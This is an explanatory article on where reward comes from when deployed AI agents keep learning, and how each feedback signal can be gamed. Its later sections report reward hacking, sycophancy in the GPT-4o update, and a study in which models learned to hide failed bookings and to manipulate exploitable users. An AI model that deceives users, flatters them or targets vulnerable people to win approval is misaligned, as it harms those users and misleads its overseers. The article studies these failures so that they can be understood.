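# Where reward comes from when AI agents learn on the job, and how each source can be gamed

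## What does learning on the job mean, and why does it need a reward?

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out tasks such as running code, clicking through websites, editing files or answering customers. The model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In most products, the company leaves these weights unchanged after releasing the model until a replacement is ready. Learning on the job, or deployment-time learning, means that the agent's real work after release has a lasting effect on its later behaviour. For example, a support agent might handle its hundredth refund better than its first because of the ones in between.

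To improve, the agent needs both experience and a signal that distinguishes the refunds that went well from the ones that went badly. In reinforcement learning, the family of methods behind much of the recent progress in agents, that signal is a number called the reward.

### Reinforcement learning in a few steps

The model attempts a task, usually many times in parallel, and a grader scores each attempt. The training method then adjusts the weights so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this field for the research group Epoch AI, say the grader is typically automatic, such as a software test or a second language model with a marking scheme. The reward is the score that the training method tries to raise, so anything the score leaves out doesn't affect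 the update.

GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, compares a model's attempts at the same task. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts, of which four pass (reward 1) and twelve fail (reward 0), so the average reward is 0.25. In a simple version of the algorithm, each passing attempt gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25, and the algorithm uses these credits to update the model's weights. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. The comparison also requires many attempts from an identical starting point, which is easy to arrange in a laboratory but rarely possible on the job.

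### What a pre-built environment contains

Laboratories get those identical starting points from pre-built environments, which are simulated tasks with graders that someone makes and checks before any model trains on them. One environment might contain a snapshot of a code repository with failing tests, where the task is to make them pass. Another might be a clone of Airbnb, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for given dates.

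*Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research project, built working imitations of applications such as a booking site and a bank, each with a database that the researchers own. Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the database. For a booking task, the grader checks for the required change by comparing the database before and after the attempt. For a question, it compares the agent's answer with one that the builders' software read from the database when it generated the task. A language model makes the final comparison, so an answer of $288 passes when the reference is $287.62. The model is given only the outcome and the reference, not the agent's account of what it did, so an agent cannot earn reward by claiming a success that did not happen.

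Pandya and colleagues also say they did not train on real accounts because each attempt would write to somebody's mailbox or bank account, there would be no reset between tries, and the true state of the application would be hidden behind the screen. Imitations avoid these problems but cost money to build. Barber and Denain's interviewees put most tasks at $200 to $2,000 each, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of a product as complex as Slack.

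### Three places to keep what an agent learns

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) sorts learning after release by where the change is stored. It can be in the context, the text available to the model during one session, which is lost when the session ends. It can be in an external store, such as notes, records of earlier chats or files describing skills, which the agent writes to and reads from in later sessions while the weights stay fixed. Or it can be in the weights. Only changes to the store or the weights outlast the session, so only those count as deployment-time learning here.

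Pacchiardi and colleagues describe context and memory features as already in wide use and changes to the weights as "under research". That fits the familiar chat assistants. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that telling a model during a chat that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, and that when Anthropic's Claude appears to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database. But the description is slightly out of date for coding. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports that the coding company Cursor trains a model's weights on live use, pooled across its users, and releases a new checkpoint (one saved version of the model) as often as every five hours.

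*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) measures, in a controlled comparison, how much training the weights adds to a good memory. The agent worked through streams of related tasks, such as 22 repairs to one code repository, and was scored on each task before it could learn from it. With no learning, it succeeded 28.8% of the time. Replaying its earlier attempts into the context raised that to 49.4%, and adding weight training with GRPO raised it to 51.6%. In Pacchiardi's terms, the replayed attempts are a store because they remain after the task that produced them.

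Although the last step was small, it changed how the agents behaved. Agents with replayed experience looked fewer things up, as one would hope, but they also often skipped inspecting and checking the task at hand. Adding GRPO partly restored those habits. These results come from one small model on 109 benchmark tasks that already had graders. They bear on where to store what an agent learns when the reward is sound, but they are little guide to live work, where the reward may not be sound.

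Agents that learn through memory also need some judgment of their attempts. The store in that experiment kept either the highest-scoring attempt from each round or only successful ones, so the grader's scores determined what the agent would remember. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents whose weights never change and which learn entirely from feedback after each episode. The weakest feedback it uses corresponds to a customer confirming that a problem is resolved, a later check passing or a human reviewer signing off. A richer kind gives the agent the verified sequence of correct actions after a failure. The paper sets aside how noisy such feedback would be in a real workplace, which is a reasonable way to begin, but that noise causes much of the difficulty.

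### The case for learning in deployment

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued for moving learning into deployment at some length, most fully in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026). Patel starts from a puzzle. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from a website, yet agents have improved more slowly at using computers than at coding. Patel's explanation is that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable: a thousand copies of the agent must be able to attempt it in parallel against a simulator that replays exactly. A thousand agents cannot rehearse the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon will block them. (Patel grants other causes too, such as a shortage of good visual training data.)

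Clones of websites can solve that problem. Patel doubts that anything similar exists for building a business, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result comes only once, after months or years, and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed to find out which decision mattered.

Patel's other main argument is that only deployment reveals what an organisation is really like, what people there use the agent for and which mistakes the agent tends to make. Patel estimates that 30 to 50% of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and almost none of that work improves the model.

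An agent might be able to learn on the job just by taking notes. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel compares this to a line of students who have never touched a saxophone, each of whom plays once and leaves written advice for the next. No amount of advice would let the last student play well on the first try. The analogy works well for physical skills, but it is less clear that it applies to work such as processing insurance claims. The large gain from replayed attempts in Mirtaheri and colleagues' experiment suggests that some office-like work is different from learning the saxophone. But their longest stream had only 44 tasks, far short of the months on a job that Patel has in mind.

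Patel concedes that data is a serious obstacle, because updating weights takes a great deal of it and one workplace supplies little. One possible solution is on-policy self-distillation, which trains the model to predict, without the session in context, what it would have predicted with the whole session in context. That calculation uses no outcome score, but a reward still decides when it runs in Patel's sketch of 2027. An agent works alongside someone for a week, the person gives a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and a thumbs-up triggers the distillation. The self-distillation method that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested, with mixed results, also relies on a grader. The copy of the model that acts as teacher is given a successful attempt or, if there is none, the grader's feedback.

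Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of reinforcement learning. They argue that the best agents never stop learning in what they call measurable deployment, where the world is too complicated for the agent ever to find the best possible behaviour and the agent still receives a reward after release. A program that has solved checkers can stop, since nothing remains to improve. Most deployed agents face a world that keeps changing. Their own actions alter it (a recommender changes its users' tastes), outside conditions shift, the owners' goals change, and situations arise that no training covered.

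Some deployed systems already learn on the job successfully. In 2021, Lyft began matching drivers with riders using a system that updated itself from live results, and the company credited it with more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor reports that a version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Both systems make one small kind of decision many times (Tab handles over 400 million requests a day) and soon find out how it went. An agent that spends a week on a single project has neither advantage.

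Behdin and colleagues consider the safety objection that a fixed model is easier to test thoroughly before release. They reply that a fixed model either gets worse as the world changes or needs people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is a fair answer to anyone who would never update a model, but a weaker one to someone who would retrain every few months and test each version. They accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation, and object mainly that humans, rather than the agent, decide when and how it happens, though many people would consider that human control an advantage.

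### The opposing bet

According to Patel, the large laboratories are betting the other way. They expect a model trained on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments to acquire general habits of planning, persisting and recovering from errors, and then to pick up the particulars of a job within a session. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a long enough context window could hold a record of six months' work, with no need to change the model's weights. Training is expensive, but the cost is spread over billions of sessions.

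Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* predicts that whole occupations will be automated in a related way, first by training on data from human professionals and then by reinforcement learning in custom environments that capture more of what the job involves. Mechanize sells such environments, so it has a financial interest in this forecast. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, has no such product to sell and also thinks that scaling current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

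One argument for training skills before deployment is efficiency, since otherwise every copy of an agent would have to learn spreadsheets afresh at every company. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but argues that most jobs consist largely of skills specific to one workplace. His example is a biologist who judges whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A laboratory could train an image classifier for that, but it would need another for the next small task, and the laboratory down the road would need a different set.

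Keeping information in context takes far more memory than storing it in a model's weights. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. Training stores about 0.075 bits in the weights for each token read, which is about 35 million times less. An agent that kept everything it had ever seen in its context would need a very large amount of memory, although better compression could reduce that amount.

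The evidence on whether simulated practice carries over to real work is mixed. Pandya and colleagues found that training in shallow imitations lowered a model's accuracy on live websites from 80% to 75%, while training in detailed imitations of the same domains raised it from 80% to 85% on one test and from 48% to 65% on another. So practice can transfer if the environment is built well. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, said that a lasting gap between environments and reality could hold AI back, but he thought this unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent. Jackson and colleagues trace the remaining gap in coding to the difficulty of simulating the person using the computer, which is much harder than simulating the computer itself.

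The two bets are partly compatible. Patel expects environment training to make agents competent enough to put to work, and expects them to learn the rest on the job.

### Proxies, Goodhart's law and the source of the reward

Nobody can measure good work directly, so every reward is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. For example, passing tests stands in for working software. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Reinforcement learning makes the reward a target by training the model to maximise it. When a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, researchers call it reward hacking or specification gaming. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a metric that penalises complex code. A model may learn to split its code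 into artificially small functions, which improves the score without helping the programmer.

Pre-built environments have this problem too. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and one described models that looked up later versions of a code repository, which already contained the solution. But the builder can find and fix such a flaw, then rerun the same task before customers use the model. The builder also chose the reward and, in the better environments, knows the right answer.

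When an agent learns by booking real trips, its trainers have no reference answer to check each booking against. They have only what the workplace records, such as a thumbs-up from the traveller, a booking that nobody changed, a closed ticket, a completed sale, or the agent's own report of success. Any of these can look fine when the work was bad. A customer can approve of a wrong answer, and a ticket can be closed with the problem unsolved.

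Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to cases where a signal "exists and can be trusted", and they name click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. A company can count clicks reliably, but more clicks may not mean that people got what they wanted, and an agent that trains on clicks will learn to produce them either way.

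## Which signals does a deployed agent receive, and how do they become rewards?

A workplace records six kinds of signal about an agent's work, grouped here by source: users' explicit approval, users' behaviour, completion flags, business metrics, the agent's own assessment, and written corrections. None of these is a reward until someone converts it into a number or some other training target, and the conversion introduces errors of its own.

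### Six sources

Approval signals are the easiest to convert into rewards, since a thumbs-up can become +1 and a thumbs-down −1, but few users give them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot gave a heart-shaped "Love" reaction to about 0.1% of its messages. They therefore trained a second model to predict the heart, using a million examples labelled 1 (heart) or 0 (no heart). Its predicted probability became part of the reward for the chatbot's answers in training. This method can score every answer, including those no user saw. However, the labels treat a message that nobody reacted to as a 0, although many silent users may have been content.

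Companies infer behavioural signals from what users do after the agent has acted, such as keeping an edit, repeating a request or returning a product. Han and colleagues also list whether the user continues the conversation and whether the user comes back the next day. Almost every interaction produces a signal of this kind. A simple rule can convert these signals into rewards, such as +1 for an edit that the user keeps and −1 for one that the user deletes. But the company has to decide how to score silence, because a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

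Completion flags include passed tests, closed tickets and payments that went through. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) distinguishes execution feedback, which is the output of running a program (logs, error messages, test results), from correctness feedback, which is a yes or no from a checker built for that kind of task. Good pre-built environments have such a checker. Many workplaces have only execution feedback, and a refund command can run without an error and still pay the wrong customer.

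Business metrics, such as sales, retention or cost per case, are often the signals closest to what the company wants from the agent and the hardest to trace to its actions. A month's retention figure depends on thousands of conversations, along with prices, competitors and the season. Han and colleagues predicted several user signals well, but they caution that very long-term ones, such as retention, can be much harder to model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes a similar difficulty with any reward that arrives only at the end of a long task. Scoring progress during the task would help, but it requires a reliable way to measure that progress.

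In self-assessment, the agent or a copy of the same model reads the record of each attempt and grades the attempt immediately. Unless someone supplies outside evidence, though, the grader has no information that the agent didn't have.

Corrections in words, such as "I wanted the blue one", can contain the most information, but they take the most work to convert into rewards because they aren't numerical.

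The table compares the six. Its last column shows how an agent could move each signal without doing better work.

| Signal | Frequency | Delay | Main source of noise | Who controls the channel | Can the agent influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | Rare | Seconds to minutes | Users approve of failures they cannot see | The user | Yes, by pleasing the user or asking for a good rating |
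| Users' behaviour | Almost every interaction | Seconds (a kept edit) to weeks (a returned product) | One action can have several meanings | The user acts; the company decides what to log | Yes, by making some actions easier or more tempting |
| Completion flag | Every task that has a check | Seconds to days | The check covers only part of the goal | The company's software, and sometimes the agent | Often directly, if it can close tickets or edit tests |
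| Business metric | Continuous in total, rarely tied to one action | Days to months | Many other causes move the figure | The company | Yes, through what it says and offers to customers |
| Self-assessment | Every attempt | Almost none | The grader shares the agent's blind spots | The developer, who sets up the grader | Yes, through its own account of the work |
| Correction in words | Common in long conversations | One message to weeks | Vague, personal or mistaken comments | The user writes; usually a model interprets | Partly, by making errors harder to notice |

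### Learning from corrections in words

A correction can contain information the agent had no way of knowing. *Learning on the Job* measured the benefit in simulated banking support. An agent that kept notes and was told only whether each conversation had succeeded reached 1.6 times the success rate of an agent without memory. When it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, the ratio rose to 2.6. Customers who complain seldom provide such a complete correction.

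In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked models to revise flawed answers, with and without the comments that real users had made about them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 70% of cases without the comment and 89% with it. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, went from 26% to 53%. These sizes are rough because a judge model rated the fixes, and its ratings on these conversations matched those of human annotators only weakly. But gains were similar on errors that the researchers had planted, where the judge's ratings mostly matched the humans'.

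How often users write feedback depends on what counts as feedback. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had a model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of the messages, users were trying again with added feedback or clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a much stricter count from the same collection, in which 3.9% of conversations contained feedback, some of it no more specific than "wrong". They also interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback. One is verifiability, since people can't usefully correct answers they have no way to check.

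Many comments apply only to the person who made them. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, that doesn't mean other users want vegan pasta. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a model judged that 47.9% of the comments should apply to all users who ask the same question. Training a shared model on the rest would apply individual users' preferences to everyone.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that some praise came from people who were trying to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules and were encouraging it to go further. They also found that GPT-4o-mini, when given whole conversations to label, missed nearly two thirds of the feedback they had marked by hand.

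One way to train on a correction is to have the model rewrite its answer using the comment, then train it to prefer the rewrite to the original. Jin and colleagues did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For mathematics, their simulated users pointed out the wrong step without giving the answer. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%.

For ordinary conversations, Jin and colleagues first discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Such a filter may discard good corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a stronger model compare two revisions, one made with the user's comment and one without, in cases where only the one made with the comment had fixed the problem. On real conversations, the model chose the fixed revision 34% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written both, and 54% of the time when Qwen3-8B had.

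Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a rewrite or a separate judge. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint alongside the original question and recalculates how likely it would have been to produce each token of its answer. The credit for a token is:

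log P(token, given the conversation and the complaint) − log P(token, given the conversation alone)

When the user's complaint is added to the model's context, the superfluous words become less probable, so they receive negative credit and training makes them rarer. If the user's next message is about something else, the probabilities with and without it are nearly equal, and training changes little.

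Training Qwen3-8B this way on 14,000 real conversations that contained feedback raised its scores on five benchmarks by 0.8 to 2.6 points. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced smaller gains and slightly lowered the score for mathematics and coding. The method also adapts quickly to one person. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the model will adapt just as readily to a user who steers it towards unsafe behaviour.

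### OpenClaw-RL, step by step

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train an agent while people use it, combining a numerical vote with learning from corrections. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. In their system, it sends each request to a model on a server. The next request includes what happened after the model's last response, either the user's reply or the output of a tool the agent called, so the server receives this feedback automatically.

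A judge model reads the response and what followed, and votes +1, 0 or −1. It is instructed to vote +1 if the user moves on or says thanks, or if a tool returns a result without an error. It should vote −1 if the user asks for a change or repeats or rephrases the request, or if the agent's action caused an error. Ambiguous cases get 0. A request for a change counts against the response even when the user has only just thought of the change. The vote combines approval, behaviour and completion flags in one number.

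The judge also decides whether the reply contains information that would have improved the response. If so, it writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, if the user says "you should have checked the file first", the hint might be to read the file before answering. The system adds the hint to the original prompt and computes which words the same model would now find likely at each point in its response. The model with the hint is called the teacher, and training moves the model without the hint towards the teacher's probabilities. This makes it more likely to check the file next time without being told.

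The combined loss, the quantity that training tries to lower, is, for each token i of the response:

Lᵢ = w₁ · Lᵢ(vote) + w₂ · Lᵢ(hint)

Wang and colleagues set both weights, w₁ and w₂, to 1. The vote term falls when the model makes the tokens of a +1 response more likely or those of a −1 response less likely. The hint term falls when the model's probabilities move towards the teacher's, and it is zero when there is no hint. It looks at the four tokens that the model considered most likely at each position and gives each token v a push of:

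Aᵥ = pᵥ × (log T(v) − log S(v)), with the bracket limited to between −1 and +1

S(v) is the model's own probability for the token, T(v) is the teacher's, and pᵥ is S(v) rescaled so that the four values add up to 1. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the bracket comes to −1.6, which the limit cuts to −1. Without the limit, a few extreme disagreements could dominate the update. For the same reason, the judge writes three hints, and the system uses the one whose teacher's likely tokens best match the model's.

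The vote term uses the GRPO algorithm without its usual comparison between attempts, because a live request gets only one response. Wang and colleagues instead use the vote itself as the credit. A "thanks" therefore counts the same whether the task was easy or hard, whereas ordinary GRPO gives more credit for success on a task where most attempts fail.

Unusually, the system updates the weights after every 16 samples and deploys the new version without making users wait. By contrast, Ronak Malde, founder of the training company Trajectory, says in AI Engineer's *Scaling up Continual Learning* (2026) that his team still trains in offline batches and then re-uploads the model.

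Malde also describes how hints can backfire, a problem he calls hint leakage. Suppose a user can't log in, and the hint gives the cause, an expired login token. A model trained to imitate a teacher that has seen this hint may learn to skip the investigation. Malde's remedy is to have another model rewrite the hint as advice to search the logs. Wang and colleagues forbid such specifics in their hint-writing instructions for one group of tool-using agents, but not in those for the personal assistant.

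### What the simulated users rewarded

To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model play three users. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and so was the judge. All the work concerned school mathematics problems:

- A student wanted homework that did not look AI-written, which meant no bold text, numbered lists or boxed final answers.
- A teaching assistant wanted detailed grading and considered anything under 100 tokens insufficient.
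- A teacher wanted friendly comments, which the experiment identified by warm phrases such as "well done!" or "excellent!"

No user mentioned these preferences in the opening message. The agent passed once its first response satisfied them in three consecutive sessions. When the three users shared one model, this took 10.3 sessions on average over five trials, compared with 15.0 when each user had a separately trained model. In the shared setting, the agent needed 14.1 sessions with the vote alone and 29.7 with the hints alone, so combining them helped.

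Training the weights was clearly faster than storing notes only when the users shared a model. With separate users, Mem0 and Cognee, two systems that store notes and don't change the weights, each needed 15.1 sessions, practically the same as weight training. Wang and colleagues suggest that sharing helped because the three preferences reinforced one another. The amount of feedback may also matter, since three people working at once give a shared model about three times as much.

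Each preference is easy to satisfy without good work. Homework can be free of bold text and get the sum wrong. A hundred tokens of grading can be padding, and "well done!" fits any piece of homework. In one of the published before-and-after examples, the comment "Correct answer: 189 hours" grew into several sentences of praise with emoji, which may or may not have been more useful to the student. Users are entitled to their tastes in style, and the experiment is a reasonable test of how fast an agent can pick them up. But the pass mark measured the same surface features that the users asked for, so the session counts contain no information about whether the mathematics or the grading got better or worse. (The appendix also prints instructions for a rather different student, who wants the method explained and must not ask the assistant to hide its help. It is unclear which student produced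 the figures.)

The rule that thanks earn +1 looks riskier outside this experiment. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had two small models serve simulated airline and retail customers for 30 days. Each night, the agents trained on conversations that a separate model had accepted based on how the customer signed off. Only 47 of the 232 conversations accepted for the larger agent, which had 1.7 billion parameters, had succeeded. The separate model had interpreted the customers correctly. They were sincerely grateful because they could not see the company's database and did not know that the agent had failed.

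Over the month, that agent's success rate on test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Agents that trained only on true successes also declined, to 13%, so the nightly training probably caused some of the drop. With three runs of each kind, the gap between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. The count of failures that received thanks is a more reliable result.

### One refund, six scores

In this invented example, a customer's $80 kettle arrives broken, and the customer asks an online shop's support agent for a refund. The shop's policy is to refund faulty goods to the customer's card. The agent picks the wrong option in the refund tool and issues $80 in store credit. The tool reports success, and the agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way. The customer writes "Great, thanks!", clicks the thumbs-up and leaves, and the ticket closes. Nine days later the customer starts a new chat to complain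 that the money never reached the card.

| Signal | What the shop has on record | When | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | A thumbs-up | Day 0 | +1 |
| Users' behaviour | The customer leaves satisfied, then repeats the request | Day 0, then day 9 | +1, then −1 |
| Completion flag | The refund tool reports success and the ticket closes | Day 0 | +1 |
| Business metric | The case cost little to handle, but the customer never buys again | End of month, then months later | +1, then −1 |
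| Self-assessment | A copy of the agent reads the chat and finds it quick, polite and complete | Day 0 | +1 |
| Correction in words | "I asked for my money back on my card, not store credit" | Day 9 | −1, with a hint to check the refund method |

The only scores on day 0 are four positive ones. Three of them (the customer's thanks, the customer's departure and the self-assessment) depend on the agent's statement that the refund was on its way, so they don't independently confirm it. The fourth, the completion flag, comes from a tool that checked whether the command ran, not whether it was the right command. Averaging the four scores would not reveal the mistake.

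By day 9, an agent that trains every night, or after every 16 samples, has already learned from the +1 reward. The complaint may not undo this, because OpenClaw-RL scores a response by what comes next in the same session. The complaint opens a new session, so the judge has no earlier response to mark down. The shop would have to link the two chats itself.

The scores can also penalize a correct decision. Suppose the kettle had worked for three years, the guarantee had run out, and the agent had correctly refused a refund. The customer might well click the thumbs-down, ask again and shop elsewhere, and a judge that read the complaint could write a hint that the agent should give the refund.

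## What does a model learn when users' approval is the reward?

The customer with the broken kettle gave a sincere thumbs-up, but an agent that trains on that rating becomes more likely to issue store credit while announcing a refund. Training on approval reinforces whatever makes people approve, including both good work and sycophancy, the practice of telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their own interests.

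### Why approval and benefit come apart

People like to hear that they are right. In one of two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other endorsed them less. People who talked to the more endorsing version gave themselves a 25% higher score for having been in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A thumbs-up button would have captured the higher ratings but not the reduced willingness to repair the relationship.

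Users also rate answers before they see the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. A classifier flagged those in which the chatbot might distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting every message to a partner. These conversations got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had visibly come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted, or judged something, against their own values, and many of those users said they regretted it. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer, so the data show that users seldom penalise this kind of help, but not that they prefer it.

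Users who cannot see what the agent did may approve of the wrong things. Kongsilp measured approval in 292 simulated customer-service conversations before any training. In the retail tasks, customers ended the conversation with clear approval after 50% of the successes and 6% of the failures, which is a usable signal. In the airline tasks, they did so after 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so a reward for approval would mostly have reinforced failure. The right outcome in some airline tasks is a refusal, which may explain part of the reversal. These percentages are based on only 34 approvals in all.

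Politeness also distorts the reward, even when users know that the agent has failed. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, a customer asked for loafers, the agent bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying and left. The model that scored customers' reactions gave this goodbye the top score. Three of the five agents that depended on these scores learned from between one and three such goodbyes on their first night. Their test scores fell from about 13 out of 100 to 3 or lower by the next day and never recovered.

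### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval failing as a reward in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

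OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of rewards, and this update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data, among other things. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

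Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.5 points, and three separate changes each shift the balance by 0.2 points towards flattery. The honest answer stays ahead after any one or two of the changes, so a team that tests them one at a time finds nothing wrong. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.1 points.

OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights or the result of training without the thumbs ratings, so it doesn't show how much those ratings contributed. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was blunter and said that OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

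The update had generally done well in OpenAI's offline tests. It had also done well in an A/B test, in which a small number of users receive the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision the company later called wrong.

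The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had just added to the reward. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should do well on a count of thumbs-ups even if its answers haven't improved. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that didn't depend on users' approval.

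Afterwards, OpenAI said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B tests look good, and that it would add tests for sycophancy. In a later post, it said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on ways to measure long-term usefulness, not just immediate approval.

### An early warning from simulated users

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how far training on approval could go. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, played by language models, and their ratings were its reward.

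The training method, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), can learn from ratings of single answers, without comparing two answers to the same question. After each round of training, the users rated the new model's answers, and the cycle repeated until the model's reward stopped rising. Williams and colleagues tried this in four settings.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
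|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like chats | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking help | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, discourage the booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice on a risky choice, such as trying smoking | A pleasant experience after going ahead | Leave out the risks so that the user goes ahead |
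| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This was surprising because the original model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of its risky-choice advice, and KTO can reinforce only what a model already produces. Random variation in the model's answers evidently produced enough bad ones to reinforce. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful.

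The booking setting is closest to an agent's ordinary work. The booking tool returned an error that users could not see, and users tended to rate an agent badly if it mentioned the error. Users don't have to be gullible to rate this way, since most people would rather hear that their flight is booked.

### Why a model would single out 2% of users

The therapy setting needs unusual users, because most people would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the simulated users into two groups. Exploitable users, whose background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, approved of harmful encouragement, while users whose descriptions suggested independence did not. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else proper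 advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose that manipulation changes the reward by +1 with an exploitable user and by −1 with anyone else. Manipulating everybody gives an average of:

0.02 × (+1) + 0.98 × (−1) = −0.96

Manipulating only the exploitable users gives:

0.02 × (+1) + 0.98 × 0 = +0.02

With these rewards, indiscriminate manipulation raises the average reward only if more than half of all users are exploitable, while targeted manipulation raises it as long as any are. The average gain of 0.02 is small, but the model can still learn to target exploitable users because each rated conversation mostly changes how it behaves in similar conversations. It therefore learns how to treat people like the 2% from their ratings, and the other ratings do little to correct that.

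The model doesn't need to recognise exploitable users perfectly. If it identifies 80% of them, it gains 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 on average. It still gains overall if it mistakenly manipulates fewer than about 1.6% of the other users (0.016 ÷ 0.98). That error rate is hard to achieve from a single short message, but an agent that remembers months of conversations with someone has much more information.

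Paid raters give a model much less opportunity to exploit the weaknesses of individuals. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people hired by the developer compare a model's answers. As Williams and colleagues point out, the model usually has no information about which rater will see its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share. When users do the rating, the person who sends the message also grades the reply.

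### Safety data, vetoes and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix public safety datasets into every round of training, which reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the mix.

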